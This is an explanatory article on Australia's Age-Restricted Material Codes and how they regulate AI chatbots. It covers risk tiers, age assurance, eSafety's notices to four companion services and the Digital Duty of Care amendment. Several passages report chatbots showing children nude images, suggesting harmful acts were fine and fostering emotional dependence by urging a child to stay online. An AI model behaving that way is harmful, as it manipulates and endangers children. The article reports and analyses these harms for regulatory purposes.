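# Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes and AI chatbots

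## How the codes were drafted and became law

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes are nine sets of binding rules that require online services to keep people under 18 away from pornography, high-impact violence, simulated gambling, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They apply to search engines, app stores, social media, messaging services, games, pornography sites, device makers and internet providers. They also apply to AI chatbots, both general assistants such as ChatGPT and "companions" designed to act as a friend or partner. Industry associations wrote the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, gave them legal force by registering them in June and September 2025. She is Australia's independent online safety regulator, and "eSafety" is the short name for her and her office. The codes took effect in stages between December 2025 and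 September 2026.

### The Online Safety Act's code system

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, in force since January 2022, industry drafts the rules and a public authority decides whether they become law, an arrangement known as co-regulation. The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, including search engines and app stores. Two broader sections are important for AI. Relevant electronic services are messaging, email, multiplayer gaming and dating services. Designated internet services are almost all other websites and apps that are not social media, including stand-alone chatbots.

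eSafety must first ask the bodies that represent each industry section to write a code for it. If the Commissioner is satisfied that the draft provides "appropriate community safeguards", she may register it. The code then binds every company in the section, whether or not it belongs to an industry association. If she is not satisfied, she may write a mandatory industry standard instead. Parliament can disallow a standard, but it has no equivalent period of scrutiny for a code drafted by industry, as eSafety acknowledged in a statement on the codes.

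eSafety took the work in two phases. The first dealt with unlawful material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content, and its rules took effect between December 2023 and December 2024. The Age-Restricted Material Codes are the second phase, and many documents still call them the Phase 2 codes. They cover what the regulator's guidance for companies, eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), labels class 1C and class 2 material. Class 1C is pornography showing specific fetish practices, which falls in the category that Australia's classification scheme refuses to rate at all. Class 2 is material that would earn a rating of X18+ (actual sex between consenting adults) or R18+ (realistically simulated sex, and other high-impact nudity, violence, drug use, language or themes). Written text counts as material, and so does anything an AI system generates, so a sexually explicit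 conversation with a chatbot can fall under the codes without a single image in it.

The codes are separate from Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which is probably better known abroad. Since 10 December 2025, the ban has required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The codes instead regulate what children can see or generate. A 17-year-old may hold a social media account, for example, but the platform must still protect her from pornography. A chatbot site that the ban does not cover still has duties under the codes.

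Both laws rely on age assurance, which the codes define as an umbrella term for methods of verifying or estimating a user's age. Baker McKenzie, a law firm that summarised the codes for its clients, notes that neither asking users to state their age nor forbidding children to use the service in a contract term is enough by itself.

### From first notice to registration

On 1 July 2024 eSafety sent formal notices to five industry associations. The Digital Industry Group (DIGI) represents Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, among others. The Interactive Games and Entertainment Association represents companies such as Nintendo and Roblox, and the Consumer Electronics Suppliers Association represents device sellers such as Samsung. The Australian Mobile Telecommunications Association and the Australian Telecommunications Alliance represent telecommunications companies. Under the notices,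 the codes had to prevent children from accessing class 1C and class 2 material and give all users tools to limit their own exposure to it. *Development of Phase 2 Industry Codes under the Online Safety Act* (2024), a position paper eSafety published the same day, set out what the regulator expected of the drafters.

The associations published drafts for public comment from 22 October to 22 November 2024 and invited more than 250 organisations and individuals to respond. The finished codes were due on 19 December, but the associations asked for more time, partly to take account of the new under-16 law, and eSafety agreed. They submitted seven drafts on 28 February 2025 and the eighth, for app stores, on 27 March.

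In April the Commissioner replied that, in her preliminary view, none of the drafts was good enough. According to the reasons eSafety published in May, the drafts left parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default. Several key codes contained no age assurance, and a service that cannot tell which users are children cannot reliably apply its child settings to them. The drafts also did too little about chatbots "simulating sexualised interactions with children". The Commissioner had been raising similar concerns about successive drafts since October 2024.

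The associations sent revised drafts on 20 May. There were now nine codes instead of eight, which confused the regulator's own staff. "It's 9 now, we got an extra Code in the last round", one wrote in internal messages that eSafety (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. The extra code came from splitting the social media code in two, so that a platform with a chat function could follow one set of rules for messaging and another for its core features.

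Inman Grant announced on 24 June that she would register three codes, covering search engines, hosting services and internet providers, and did so on 27 June. She asked for changes to the other six and said she would write standards herself if the responses did not satisfy her. The associations submitted final drafts on 4 July. She registered all six on 9 September, some weeks after her end-of-July target.

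### Why companion chatbots became urgent

Companion chatbots were among the main reasons for the June letter. According to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, the drafts included measures for companion chatbots, but not for those inside relevant electronic services or social media services. The gap mattered because a service that meets the legal definition of social media or messaging cannot also be a designated internet service. A company running a companion on its own website would have had duties towards children that did not apply to a company offering much the same character inside a messaging app.

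eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) lists three registered codes with provisions on AI companion chatbots: those for designated internet services, relevant electronic services, and the core features of social media. Under each code, a provider that adds such a chatbot must assess the risk that children will use it to generate restricted material, and providers whose chatbots pose the highest risk must use age assurance.

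The regulator's public concern about these products dates from February 2025, when eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* described children using chatbots for hours daily. American lawsuits added to that concern. De Silva noted one in *Crackdown on 'lawful but awful' content to protect kids* (2025), alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the death of a 16-year-old, and the Commissioner cited a wrongful death suit against the companion chatbot company Character.AI in her June speech.

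Inman Grant herself made the most widely repeated claim. In that speech, *Swimming between the digital flags*, she said schools had told eSafety that children as young as 10 were in some instances spending up to five hours a day with sexualised chatbots. A few days later, eSafety gave the source as "anecdotal reports from school nurses". Retellings differ on the details. Cyber Daily's *'Clear and present' danger* (2025) refers to children aged 10 and 11 and up to six hours a day, while Insurance Journal's *Australia Tells AI Chatbot Companies to Detail Child Protection Steps* (2025) refers to children as young as 13 and five hours.

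All of these rest on what school staff told the regulator. In her statements, she did not say how many schools or children were involved, or how anyone measured the hours. Such reports are decent evidence that some children were in trouble, and a regulator would be wrong to ignore them, but they cannot show how common the trouble was. Better evidence came only after the codes were registered. For *Talking to machines*, eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Eight per cent had used an AI companion, while 78 per cent had used a general assistant. The main findings record how often children used these tools but not for how long, so they neither confirm nor refute the five hours. They do suggest that heavy use of dedicated companions was confined to a small minority, since so few children had used one at all.

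### The associations' case, and the charge that industry wrote its own rules

The associations had to justify their approach when they asked eSafety to register the drafts. According to eSafety, they argued that measures should be proportionate to risk and applied close to where the risk arises. Under this approach, a site that exists to provide pornography must check ages, and a gateway such as a search engine or a social network must do so if its own risk is high. Other services should be able to use a less intrusive measure if it works as well, and companies should collect as little personal data as they can. The associations also wanted rules close to those in comparable countries, because a global company complies more readily with requirements it already meets elsewhere. The strictest duties therefore apply to content that the drafters judged both harmful to children and possible to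 deal with at scale. When the last codes were registered, DIGI's policy director, Jennifer Duxbury, said in *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025) that they would protect families "without losing the benefits of digital services".

Responses to the consultation were divided. According to eSafety, some supported its call for protections at every layer, from the device to the app. Digital Rights Watch (2024), a campaign group, wanted age assurance removed from the codes. It noted that the associations had called the technology "immature" in their own discussion paper and that a A$6.5 million government trial had yet to report. The second point became somewhat weaker in June 2025, when the trial's preliminary findings were that age assurance could be private, robust and effective. Those findings did not settle whether the benefits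 of age assurance justify the loss of privacy.

The technology industry did draft its own rules, as critics complain. eSafety's September announcement, *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, describes the codes as drafted "by industry, for industry". But age assurance, the most contested part, was missing from several of the drafts that industry submitted in early 2025 and was added after eSafety objected. The companion rules were also extended to social media and messaging after eSafety objected. eSafety had already shown that it would act on its threat to impose a standard. In 2023, during the first phase, it rejected the drafts for designated internet services and relevant electronic services and wrote standards for both.

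The codes also bind companies that the drafters did not represent. The member companies that eSafety names as examples are mostly large platforms, telecommunications firms and device makers. None specialises in companion apps, though the codes bind the smaller companies that do.

The complaint has more substance on two other points. First, rejecting a code delays protections. The first-phase codes that eSafety accepted in June 2023 took effect that December, while the standards it wrote to replace the rejected drafts took effect a year later, in December 2024. A regulator that wants protections soon has a reason to accept a merely adequate code, and the associations presumably knew this. Second, because industry drafted the codes, Parliament never had the chance to disallow them, although they impose age checks on millions of adults. The Senate sent the search engine code to a committee in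 August 2025, after the Commissioner had already registered it. The released messages also show that eSafety gave the associations an advance copy of its June statement and noted that they had no objections, but this is ordinary courtesy between a regulator and the bodies it works with, and weak evidence of anything worse.

### Penalties and starting dates

If a company breaks a code, eSafety can formally direct it to comply. A court can impose a civil penalty only if the company disobeys that direction. Breaching a standard, by contrast, can lead directly to penalty proceedings. eSafety has not always made this distinction in its announcements. In May and June 2025 it warned of penalties for failing to comply with "codes or standards", but in September it correctly tied the penalty under a code to breach of a direction.

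The Act sets the maximum at 30,000 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a corporation. A penalty unit is a sum that the government adjusts from time to time, and it stood at A$330 when the codes began:

30,000 × A$330 = A$9.9 million for an individual

5 × A$9.9 million = A$49.5 million for a corporation

The penalty unit is A$364 for conduct from 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). At that rate, the same calculation gives A$10.92 million and A$54.6 million. The regulator's more recent statements use the second figure.

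Most duties began six months after registration. Search engines and app stores got longer to build their age checks.

| Code | Registered | In force | Later start for age assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 27 June 2026 |
| Hosting services; internet providers | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | – |
| App stores | 9 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
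| Social media (core features); social media (messaging); relevant electronic services; designated internet services; equipment | 9 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 | – |

The relevant date for chatbots is 9 March 2026, but the codes may not last long after that. In November 2026, Parliament passed a law placing a general duty of care on online services, including AI chatbot providers, as Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reported. The September exposure draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would have repealed the industry codes and standards 12 months after royal assent. If the enacted law keeps that timetable, the codes will lapse around the end of 2027.

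## What the codes require of an AI chatbot

The codes require companies to assess the risk their chatbots pose to children and, where it is high, to check users' ages. They do not forbid chatbots to produce pornography or violent material, so adults who pass the check can still use erotic chatbots.

### Stand-alone chatbots and companion features

A chatbot with its own website or app is normally a designated internet service, and the code for those services is eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025). The code's chatbot rules apply to "high impact generative AI" services, which use machine learning models to let people produce material and can generate at least one of five categories of restricted material. A service is excluded if its controls make the risk of generating restricted material "immaterial". The definition doesn't depend on the chatbot's personality, so a homework helper, an image generator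 and a virtual girlfriend all qualify if they can produce restricted material and lack such controls.

Different rules apply when a company builds a chatbot into a social network, messaging app, game or dating service. These rules cover only an "AI companion chatbot feature". eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) defines this term in the Head Terms, the general provisions that all nine codes share. The definition repeats the test for stand-alone services, including the exception for immaterial risk, and adds that the feature must be "designed to simulate personal relationships through human-like conversations". A note explains that a personal relationship means a friendship or an intimate partnership. The duties are in eSafety's *Schedule 4* (2025) for social media and *Schedule 5* (2025) for relevant electronic services.

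Some chatbots fit neither definition. Schedule 5 excludes companion features in ordinary SMS services and workplace messaging tools. AI-written answers in a search engine come under the search code, which requires the company to tell users how the feature protects children from pornography and high-impact violence. A developer that only supplies a trained model for other businesses to build into their products provides an "enterprise" service, which Schedule 6 puts in the lowest risk tier without an assessment. The chatbot duties therefore apply to the business that offers the finished product to the public.

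Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, explained in 2026 that the Online Safety Act did not then cover a chatbot if people could interact only with the bot itself, it did not search several websites or databases, and it could not generate pornography. A companion chatbot that met these conditions could therefore fall outside the Act even if there was a material risk that it would encourage self-harm. In Australia, that risk is enough to bring a chatbot under the codes.

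### The five restricted categories

The Head Terms define each category separately, and the wording decides whether a conversation counts or only a picture.

| Category | What it covers | Can words alone qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Online pornography | Specific fetish practices (class 1C), actual sex between consenting adults, and high-impact sexual images or nudity | In practice, only for fetish material |
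| High-impact sexually explicit material | Class 2 material that describes sexual activity in a high-impact way | Yes |
| Self-harm material | Class 2 material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | Yes |
| High-impact violence material | Shocking, gratuitous or exploitative images of violence or gore, real or presented as real | No |
| Violence instruction material | Class 2 material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for violence intended to kill or cause grievous bodily harm | Yes |

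An explicit sexual conversation therefore belongs in the second category, even though most people would call it pornography. A gory story that a chatbot tells in words belongs in none of the categories unless it encourages or teaches real violence. A story extreme enough to be unlawful would come under the first-phase rules instead. The codes are stricter about written sex than about written violence, and the associations do not explain the difference in their definitions.

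The description has to reach the level of an R18+ rating, which flirting does not, and there is no formula for deciding when it does. eSafety tells companies that impact may be higher where content is detailed, prolonged, repeated or realistic, or where it encourages interactivity. Almost everything a companion chatbot does encourages interactivity, so a scene that would rate as moderate in a novel could plausibly rate higher as role-play.

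The regulator's language is looser than the definitions. An internal briefing in eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026) counts sexualised role-play as pornography. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) describes the codes as focused on images and videos, but also deals with AI-generated material and companion chatbots. The label makes little difference for material a chatbot generates, because both sexual categories lead to the same duties. It matters more for material a chatbot site stores. Schedule 6 sets further duties for generative services that also give access to existing material, such as a gallery of users' creations, but these duties cover only online pornography and self-harm material. They would mostly not apply to a library of written erotica, although the duties for generated material would apply to a chatbot writing the same erotica on request.

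None of the categories covers a chatbot that makes a child emotionally dependent on it. The lower house of Parliament addressed this gap in an amendment to the Digital Duty of Care Bill, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

### Risk assessment and tiers

A company must assess its chatbot separately for each category of material. Under Schedules 4 and 6, it rates the risk that Australian children will generate the material as high (Tier 1), moderate (Tier 2) or low (Tier 3). The tables in Schedule 5 base the rating on how likely the feature is to generate the material and don't mention children, but the company must still consider children's use among other factors.

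Other factors include the chatbot's main purpose, whether its terms permit restricted material, how many Australians use it each month, and what controls it already has. The company must write down its assessment method beforehand, have people with relevant expertise carry out the assessment, and record its reasons. For a stand-alone chatbot, it may instead skip the assessment and accept Tier 1. A chatbot whose only or main purpose is to generate one category of material is automatically in Tier 1 for that category. eSafety advises companies to choose the higher tier when a chatbot falls between two.

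The codes took effect for chatbots on 9 March 2026, but the Head Terms allowed up to six months, until 9 September, for a first assessment. Until then, a company with reasonable grounds for not fully complying, such as a need for major engineering work, could avoid a breach by showing eSafety that it was making progress.

Under **Tier 1**, the company must introduce "appropriate" age assurance and controls that keep out anyone it identifies as a child. It can check age at entry to the whole service or only before giving access to the restricted material, and it must test and monitor how well the check works. The duty applies "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable". This tier does not require the company to reduce what the chatbot will generate for adults.

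**Tier 2.** The company must either do what Tier 1 requires or, if it leaves the service open to all ages, have systems that prevent restricted output, regularly test its models for the risk of such output, and promptly fix any problems the tests find. A company that rents its model from another developer may be unable to adjust it, and the code's guidance accepts that such a company will have to rely on other controls.

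**Tier 3.** The company has none of the duties in Table 10A, the part of Schedule 6 that deals with generated material.

The second option in Tier 2 is odd if read literally, because a chatbot that prevented all restricted output would pose only an immaterial risk and so would not be in the category. The option makes sense only for chatbots with decent controls that sometimes fail, which probably describes many chatbots.

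Table 10A also sets routine duties. Companies in both upper tiers must enforce clear terms of use, let users report material, publish what they do to protect children, have enough qualified safety staff, and tell eSafety about changes that materially affect the risk. Tier 1 companies must also handle complaints about their compliance, review their reporting systems every year, consult community groups and academics, and look for safeguards before making a change that would significantly raise the risk. The companion tables in Schedules 4 and 5 have the same age-check and blocking rules, but leave some routine duties to the rules for the wider service.

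The codes appear to contain at least one drafting error. A generative AI service whose risk is immaterial falls under the general rules for websites and apps, which require even most Tier 3 services to notify eSafety of changes that would significantly alter the risk of children generating pornography or self-harm material. A high impact generative AI service in Tier 3 has no equivalent duty, although its risk is by definition greater.

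### A worked example

Marigold is a hypothetical app with its own website. It offers characters for friendship and romance, and permits erotic role-play in text. It can also generate images of its characters, but a reliable filter blocks nudity and gore. New users tick a box to say they are adults, and the company knows some teenagers tick it. Other filters catch most messages that encourage self-harm, though they sometimes fail in long conversations.

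Marigold is a high impact generative AI service under Schedule 6. Its main purpose is companionship, so it is not automatically in Tier 1 for anything, and the company has to assess all five categories. A reasonable assessment might come out like this:

| Category | Risk, and why | Tier | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact sexually explicit material | High: the rules permit it and teenagers can sign up | 1 | Age check and access control |
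| Online pornography | High: some of the role-play describes fetish practices | 1 | Age check and access control |
| Self-harm material | Moderate: the filters sometimes fail | 2 | Age check, or blocking, testing and fixing |
| High-impact violence material | Low: the filter stops gory pictures, and words do not count | 3 | None |
| Violence instruction material | Low: the model reliably refuses | 3 | None |

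If Marigold checks every user's age on entry, it meets the main duty for both sexual categories. It also meets the main duty for self-harm, because an age check is one of the two options in Tier 2. The company could then leave its unreliable self-harm filters as they are, and an adult user in a crisis would be no safer than before.

If Marigold checks ages only for the erotic role-play, teenagers can keep using the rest of the app. The company then has to take the other option for self-harm and improve its filters, which would help adults too. So closing the whole app to children looks stricter but may leave the chatbot itself less safe. This drawback of relying on age checks follows from the codes' focus on children.

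Marigold could also stop allowing erotic role-play and block it effectively. Its sexual categories would then fall to a lower tier, and it might not need an age check. If the company had built the same characters into a dating app, Schedule 5 would lead to much the same result, because the characters clearly simulate relationships.

### How much the codes leave to providers

Marigold chose every rating in that example itself. The codes don't define high, moderate or low risk with figures, so a rival with the same product could in good faith rate itself differently. A company that accepts Tier 1 without an assessment must notify eSafety, but a company that rates itself Tier 3 need not tell anyone until eSafety asks. Requiring notice from Tier 3 companies instead would better help eSafety find those that understate their risk.

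However, under the Head Terms, the correct tier depends on the criteria in the code, whatever tier the company has chosen, and eSafety can ask the company for its reasons. eSafety reports in *From homework to heartache* that it is requiring providers to demonstrate how they meet their obligations. A stand-alone chatbot company need not submit its first formal compliance report until 9 March 2027, and eSafety can request only one in any 12 months. If the codes lapse around the end of 2027, eSafety would get at most one such report from each company.

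The exception for "immaterial" risk matters most to the large general assistants, since a company that qualifies avoids Table 10A altogether. Under eSafety's guidance, a risk is immaterial if its consequences are likely to be insignificant or if it is very unlikely to occur. eSafety considers the consequences of generating restricted material almost always significant, so companies will almost always have to rely on the second test. eSafety expects a general-purpose service to screen training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs, and it warns that even when a service has clear prohibitions, there is typically some risk that users will get around them.

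That reading would make the exception hard to qualify for, but it leaves unclear who does. "Some risk" and "very low likelihood" are compatible, and a company with good filters could argue that both apply to its chatbot. The reading also comes from guidance rather than the code itself, so a court could take a different view.

The Head Terms give companies a broader way out. After weighing everything relevant, a company may decide that it is appropriate to take "no steps" to implement a measure that applies to it, and the clause makes no exception for age checks. But the company must be able to show that its approach is reasonable, given the level of risk, its size and capacity, and users' rights to privacy and free expression. If a company thinks a measure is not feasible or practicable, eSafety can also make it justify that view in writing and describe any alternatives it has adopted. A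 small developer with a low-risk product might have a fair case for doing nothing. It is hard to see how a company running an erotic chatbot popular with teenagers could have one, but the text does not rule it out.

The treatment of assistants inside social networks is unclear. The note to the definition of a companion feature distinguishes it from "productivity-focused assistants", which complete tasks or give factual answers. But eSafety's guidance suggests that any social media or messaging service with built-in generative AI capable of producing high-impact material must comply as if it had a companion feature. The guidance then repeats the full definition, which requires the feature to simulate a relationship.

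The definition should prevail because it is the part that binds companies. An image generator inside a social network would then be exempt from the companion duties, even if it produced pornography on request, while the same tool on its own website would have to meet them. The network must still consider its generative features when it assesses the risk of the whole service, but this is a weaker safeguard because the assessment covers what children might see or share on the network, not what they might generate.

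Sites that distribute AI models face even lighter requirements. Schedule 6 defines a "model distribution platform" as one that offers machine learning models and lets users upload their own. Under a note in the code, such a platform is not in the high impact category even if visitors can use a hosted model on the site to generate restricted material. Its main duties are to have terms that require customers to obey Australian content law, to act on breaches, and to give users a way to report them. It does not have to check anyone's age, so a teenager blocked by Marigold could, in principle, find a similar model there.

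### Crisis information

Under Schedule 6, a company whose chatbot is in Tier 1 for any category must set up a place on or through the service for safety information, including how to contact outside counselling and support. A help page would meet this requirement. The code also suggests pop-up notices, but only as guidance, and no measure in Table 10A requires a chatbot to recognise distress or mention a helpline during a conversation. The company doesn't have to provide any mental health service itself. The text therefore only partly supports Inman Grant's claim, in a March 2026 eSafety statement, that the codes require companion chatbots "to provide appropriate crisis and mental health information and services".

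The duty is less direct for companion features, because the companion tables in Schedules 4 and 5 do not mention counselling. Schedule 4 places a similar information duty on the social media service as a whole if it allows certain restricted material or is in one of the upper two tiers. Schedule 5 places one on Tier 1 services. The Commissioner's better-known promise that a helpline will come first concerns internet searches for suicide or self-harm content. She made it in eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

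The result is badly matched to the need for counselling. Marigold must publish counselling contacts because it permits erotic role-play, but a stand-alone chatbot that blocks all sexual content and is in Tier 2 only because it sometimes encourages self-harm does not have to.

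## Four companion chatbot services and the problem of emotional dependence

On 16 October 2025, nearly five months before the codes took effect for chatbots, eSafety used a different power to find out how four companion services treated children. It sent legal notices to Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and to the companies behind Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The notices were based on the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a government statement of the steps online services should take to protect Australians. The Expectations are not binding, as the law firm Mallesons notes in *Digital duty of care* (2026), but a company must answer a notice about them. eSafety warned that failing to answer could cost up to A$825,000 a day.

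eSafety asked how each company checked ages, enforced its own rules, staffed its safety work, trained and tested its models, and filtered both users' messages and the replies. It also asked about matters outside the codes' chatbot duties, such as whether a service told users how long they had been chatting.

eSafety published the answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. They cover July to September 2025, before the chatbot rules applied, so a poor result is not evidence that a company broke a code. eSafety also accepted the companies' answers without running technical tests.

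### What the companies reported

All four companies relied on users to state their own age, on app store ratings, or on both. The ratings did little to keep children out because, at the time, Apple's store applied its age controls only when parental controls were on. The services differed more in what they did once a child was using them.

| July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
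|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to users below its minimum age | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension |
| Response to self-harm in a user's message | Referral to support | No referral, according to eSafety | No detection | No referral |
| Checks on users' messages | All models | Some models | Keyword list for child abuse material on 56% of models; nothing for self-harm or pornography | Child abuse material on 67% of models; self-harm and pornography on 50% |
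| Checks on the chatbot's output | All relevant models | All relevant models except one that a partner hosts | None | Some models |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 (of 7 staff in total) |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |

The percentages are shares of models, so they don't show the share of conversations without checks. Half of Nomi's models, including the one it developed itself, had no input checks for self-harm or pornography. If its own model handled most chats, more than half of them went unchecked. eSafety's report also gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models without self-harm checks on their output, with 17 per cent in the text and 83 per cent in the accompanying chart. One of the two presumably has the checked and unchecked shares swapped.

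eSafety's and Chai's accounts conflict in a similar way. eSafety lists Chai among the three services that did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm. But Chai said it passed such messages to a separate model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". A test conversation might have shown which account was correct.

Character.AI did best on almost every measure, although it also had the most confirmed user reports, with 3,164 about pornography and 642 about self-harm. Nomi had none about pornography and two about self-harm. These counts are a poor guide to safety because Character.AI is the largest of the four companies, and because a report counted only if the material broke the service's own rules, which in Chub AI's case did not mention pornography.

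The answers also do not show how well any of the filters worked. eSafety asked for each tool's error rate, but Chub AI had none to provide, Nomi had stopped recording them, Chai gave ratings of high, medium or low, and Character.AI said it measured performance in other ways.

### What the companies changed, and why

eSafety welcomed several changes that it said had followed the notices. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat from its under-18 version. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Chai began to require a paid subscription for chat. Nomi promised "further age assurance functionality" but gave no date.

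The dates only partly support the idea that the notices caused this. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before the notices went out and three weeks after eSafety registered the chatbot codes. It may have been reacting to the codes or to earlier contact with eSafety, which says the company left while it was engaging with providers about the Expectations. Chub AI had already blocked explicit companions for Australians in July. Users who then searched for some companions saw a message that said the law restricted the content and advised them to use a VPN, which can disguise a user's location. Users with a VPN could probably get around the October block too.

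The link to the codes is clearer in Chai's case. Chai told eSafety that it had no free access in Australia "as of March 8th, 2026", the day before the codes took effect. It did not give the codes as its reason, but they seem the most likely explanation for the date. It is less clear whether the change protects children. A subscription keeps out casual users of any age, but a teenager with a debit card or a parent's account can still get in unless the payment method is open only to adults.

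Character.AI went further than the codes required by closing its chat service for teenagers. The codes would have allowed a well-filtered one. The closure suggests that the company had wider concerns, most likely because of the American lawsuits over harm to children. The codes probably affected how and when it checked Australians' ages more than whether it kept offering companions to children.

The notices could require companies to answer questions but not to change their services. Still, a company that must admit in writing that it has no real age checks has some reason to add them before the regulator publishes the admission. Chai and Nomi made smaller improvements that fit this pattern. Chai upgraded its reporting system and began redirecting some harmful prompts, and Nomi improved its detection of self-harm and child abuse material.

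Character.AI may not survive to run its new system. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States on 12 October 2026, with debts of more than US$50 million, and blamed high development costs. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), referred to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that Disney agreed to buy some of the assets for that amount. The court approved rules for competing bids on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If no bidder offers to keep the platform running, the company will close it. Australia probably contributed little to its troubles, since the service reportedly had fewer than 160,000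 monthly users there in mid-2025.

### Where children confide in chatbots

eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 children gives a sense of how much chatbot use the inquiry covered. The sample was demographically representative, and 79 per cent of the children had used an AI companion or assistant at some time. Of the whole sample, 4 per cent had used a companion in the previous four weeks. eSafety applied the 8 per cent who had ever used one to Australia's population of about 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17:

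0.08 × 2.5 million = 200,000 children

Five per cent of children had tried Character.AI, the most popular companion chatbot. One per cent had tried Chai, 0.4 per cent Chub AI and 0.3 per cent Nomi. The last two figures represent roughly eight and six children in the sample, so they show little except that use was rare.

Children do not need a companion app to treat a chatbot as a confidant. Of those who had used either kind of chatbot, 54 per cent had done so for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes". That category is broad enough to include advice about physical health, but 22 per cent had chatted about their feelings or challenges in their lives. As a share of all children, that is:

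0.22 × 0.79 ≈ 0.17, or 17 per cent

This is about twice the share who had ever tried a companion, so at least half of the children who confided in a chatbot must have used a general assistant. The October notices did not go to the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI or Grok. Inman Grant has said that the line between assistants and companions is starting to blur.

Of the children who had used these tools, 85 per cent said a chatbot had made them feel something positive, such as happy or reassured, and 47 per cent said one had made them feel something negative, such as worried or embarrassed. Four per cent said a chatbot had shared a nude image or video with them, and 3 per cent said one had suggested it was fine to do something that might hurt them. The children answered around the time the codes took effect and reported experiences from any point in their lives, so the results can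 serve as a baseline for judging the codes but cannot show their effect.

None of these figures measures dependence. One in five of the children who had used a chatbot did so at least daily, but a child who uses one for homework every day may have no attachment to it.

### Attachment without restricted content

Emotional dependence can develop through conversations that contain nothing the codes restrict. A companion might tell a lonely 13-year-old that it missed her, that nobody else understands her so well, and that she should stay a little longer. A company that reliably filtered out sexual, violent and self-harm material could offer this companion to children without an age check. The codes may even make such a product more attractive to build, because it avoids the cost of age assurance.

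The codes may still reduce attachment indirectly. If a company bars children from its whole service, as an erotic companion service well might, it keeps them from forming relationships with its chatbots as well as from seeing sexual content. But this effect depends on how the company chooses to comply, and it doesn't extend to companions with no restricted content.

The companies' answers give some idea of what rules on attachment might cover. Character.AI notified users of its under-18 version after they had spent an hour on the service. The other three reported no robust safeguards of this kind. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all used individual users' past conversations to tune their chatbots' responses. Such tuning makes a companion more personal, but eSafety warned that it can also lead a user down an unsafe path.

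None of the four services used sentiment analysis to check for signs that a user's mood was worsening, although Character.AI was developing a system to do so. Chai said it deliberately avoided the technique as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and checked instead for an intention to self-harm. That objection is partly reasonable, since someone writing a sad story may not be in danger, but a filter that checks only for dangerous intentions would miss a child who is slowly giving up her friends.

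Doubts about relying on industry codes extended beyond chatbots. According to Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, many participants in a Senate inquiry were sceptical of the codes, and the committee took evidence on an alternative, a "digital duty of care". Such a duty makes a company responsible for reducing foreseeable harm from its service, including harm from the service's design.

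### The Digital Duty of Care law

On 28 October 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill with an amendment on chatbots from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, whose wording the government had accepted. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, quotes the amendment, which adds a new kind of harmful material or conduct to the bill. To fall within it, a chatbot must both simulate emotional intimacy and encourage or foster "a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships".

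Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had argued for action the evening before, saying that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend "should be a huge wake up call" for Parliament. Both his argument and the amendment are about chatbots taking the place of human friends. Telecompaper noted that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots. It would also seem to allow a warm companion chatbot that encouraged a child to see her friends.

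The second element will be harder to prove. If a chatbot pleads with a child not to log off, its messages are evidence that it encourages dependence. Showing that it fosters dependence may require evidence about the child's life away from the screen, which a regulator will rarely have. A New York law signed on the same day instead bars chatbot operators from offering 12 listed categories of unsafe features to minors, or to users whose ages they have not checked. A list is easier to enforce, but a company can design features that fall outside it. Chaney's wording describes a result, which makes it harder to evade but also makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether it complies.

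The amendment has one clear advantage over the codes, which is that Chaney's test, as quoted, depends on what a chatbot does, whereas the codes' companion rules depend on what a feature is designed to do. The amendment could therefore cover a general assistant that came to act as a child's closest friend, which may be the more common case if children confide mostly in assistants.

Most of the criticism concerned the bill as a whole. In the Liberal Party's statement on the September draft, *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*, the conservative opposition objected to weak safeguards for free speech and journalism and to the powers of the communications minister. Its communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, later attacked "undefined concepts of harm", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The US ambassador,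 David Brat, said the law would burden American companies and push platforms to censor lawful speech.

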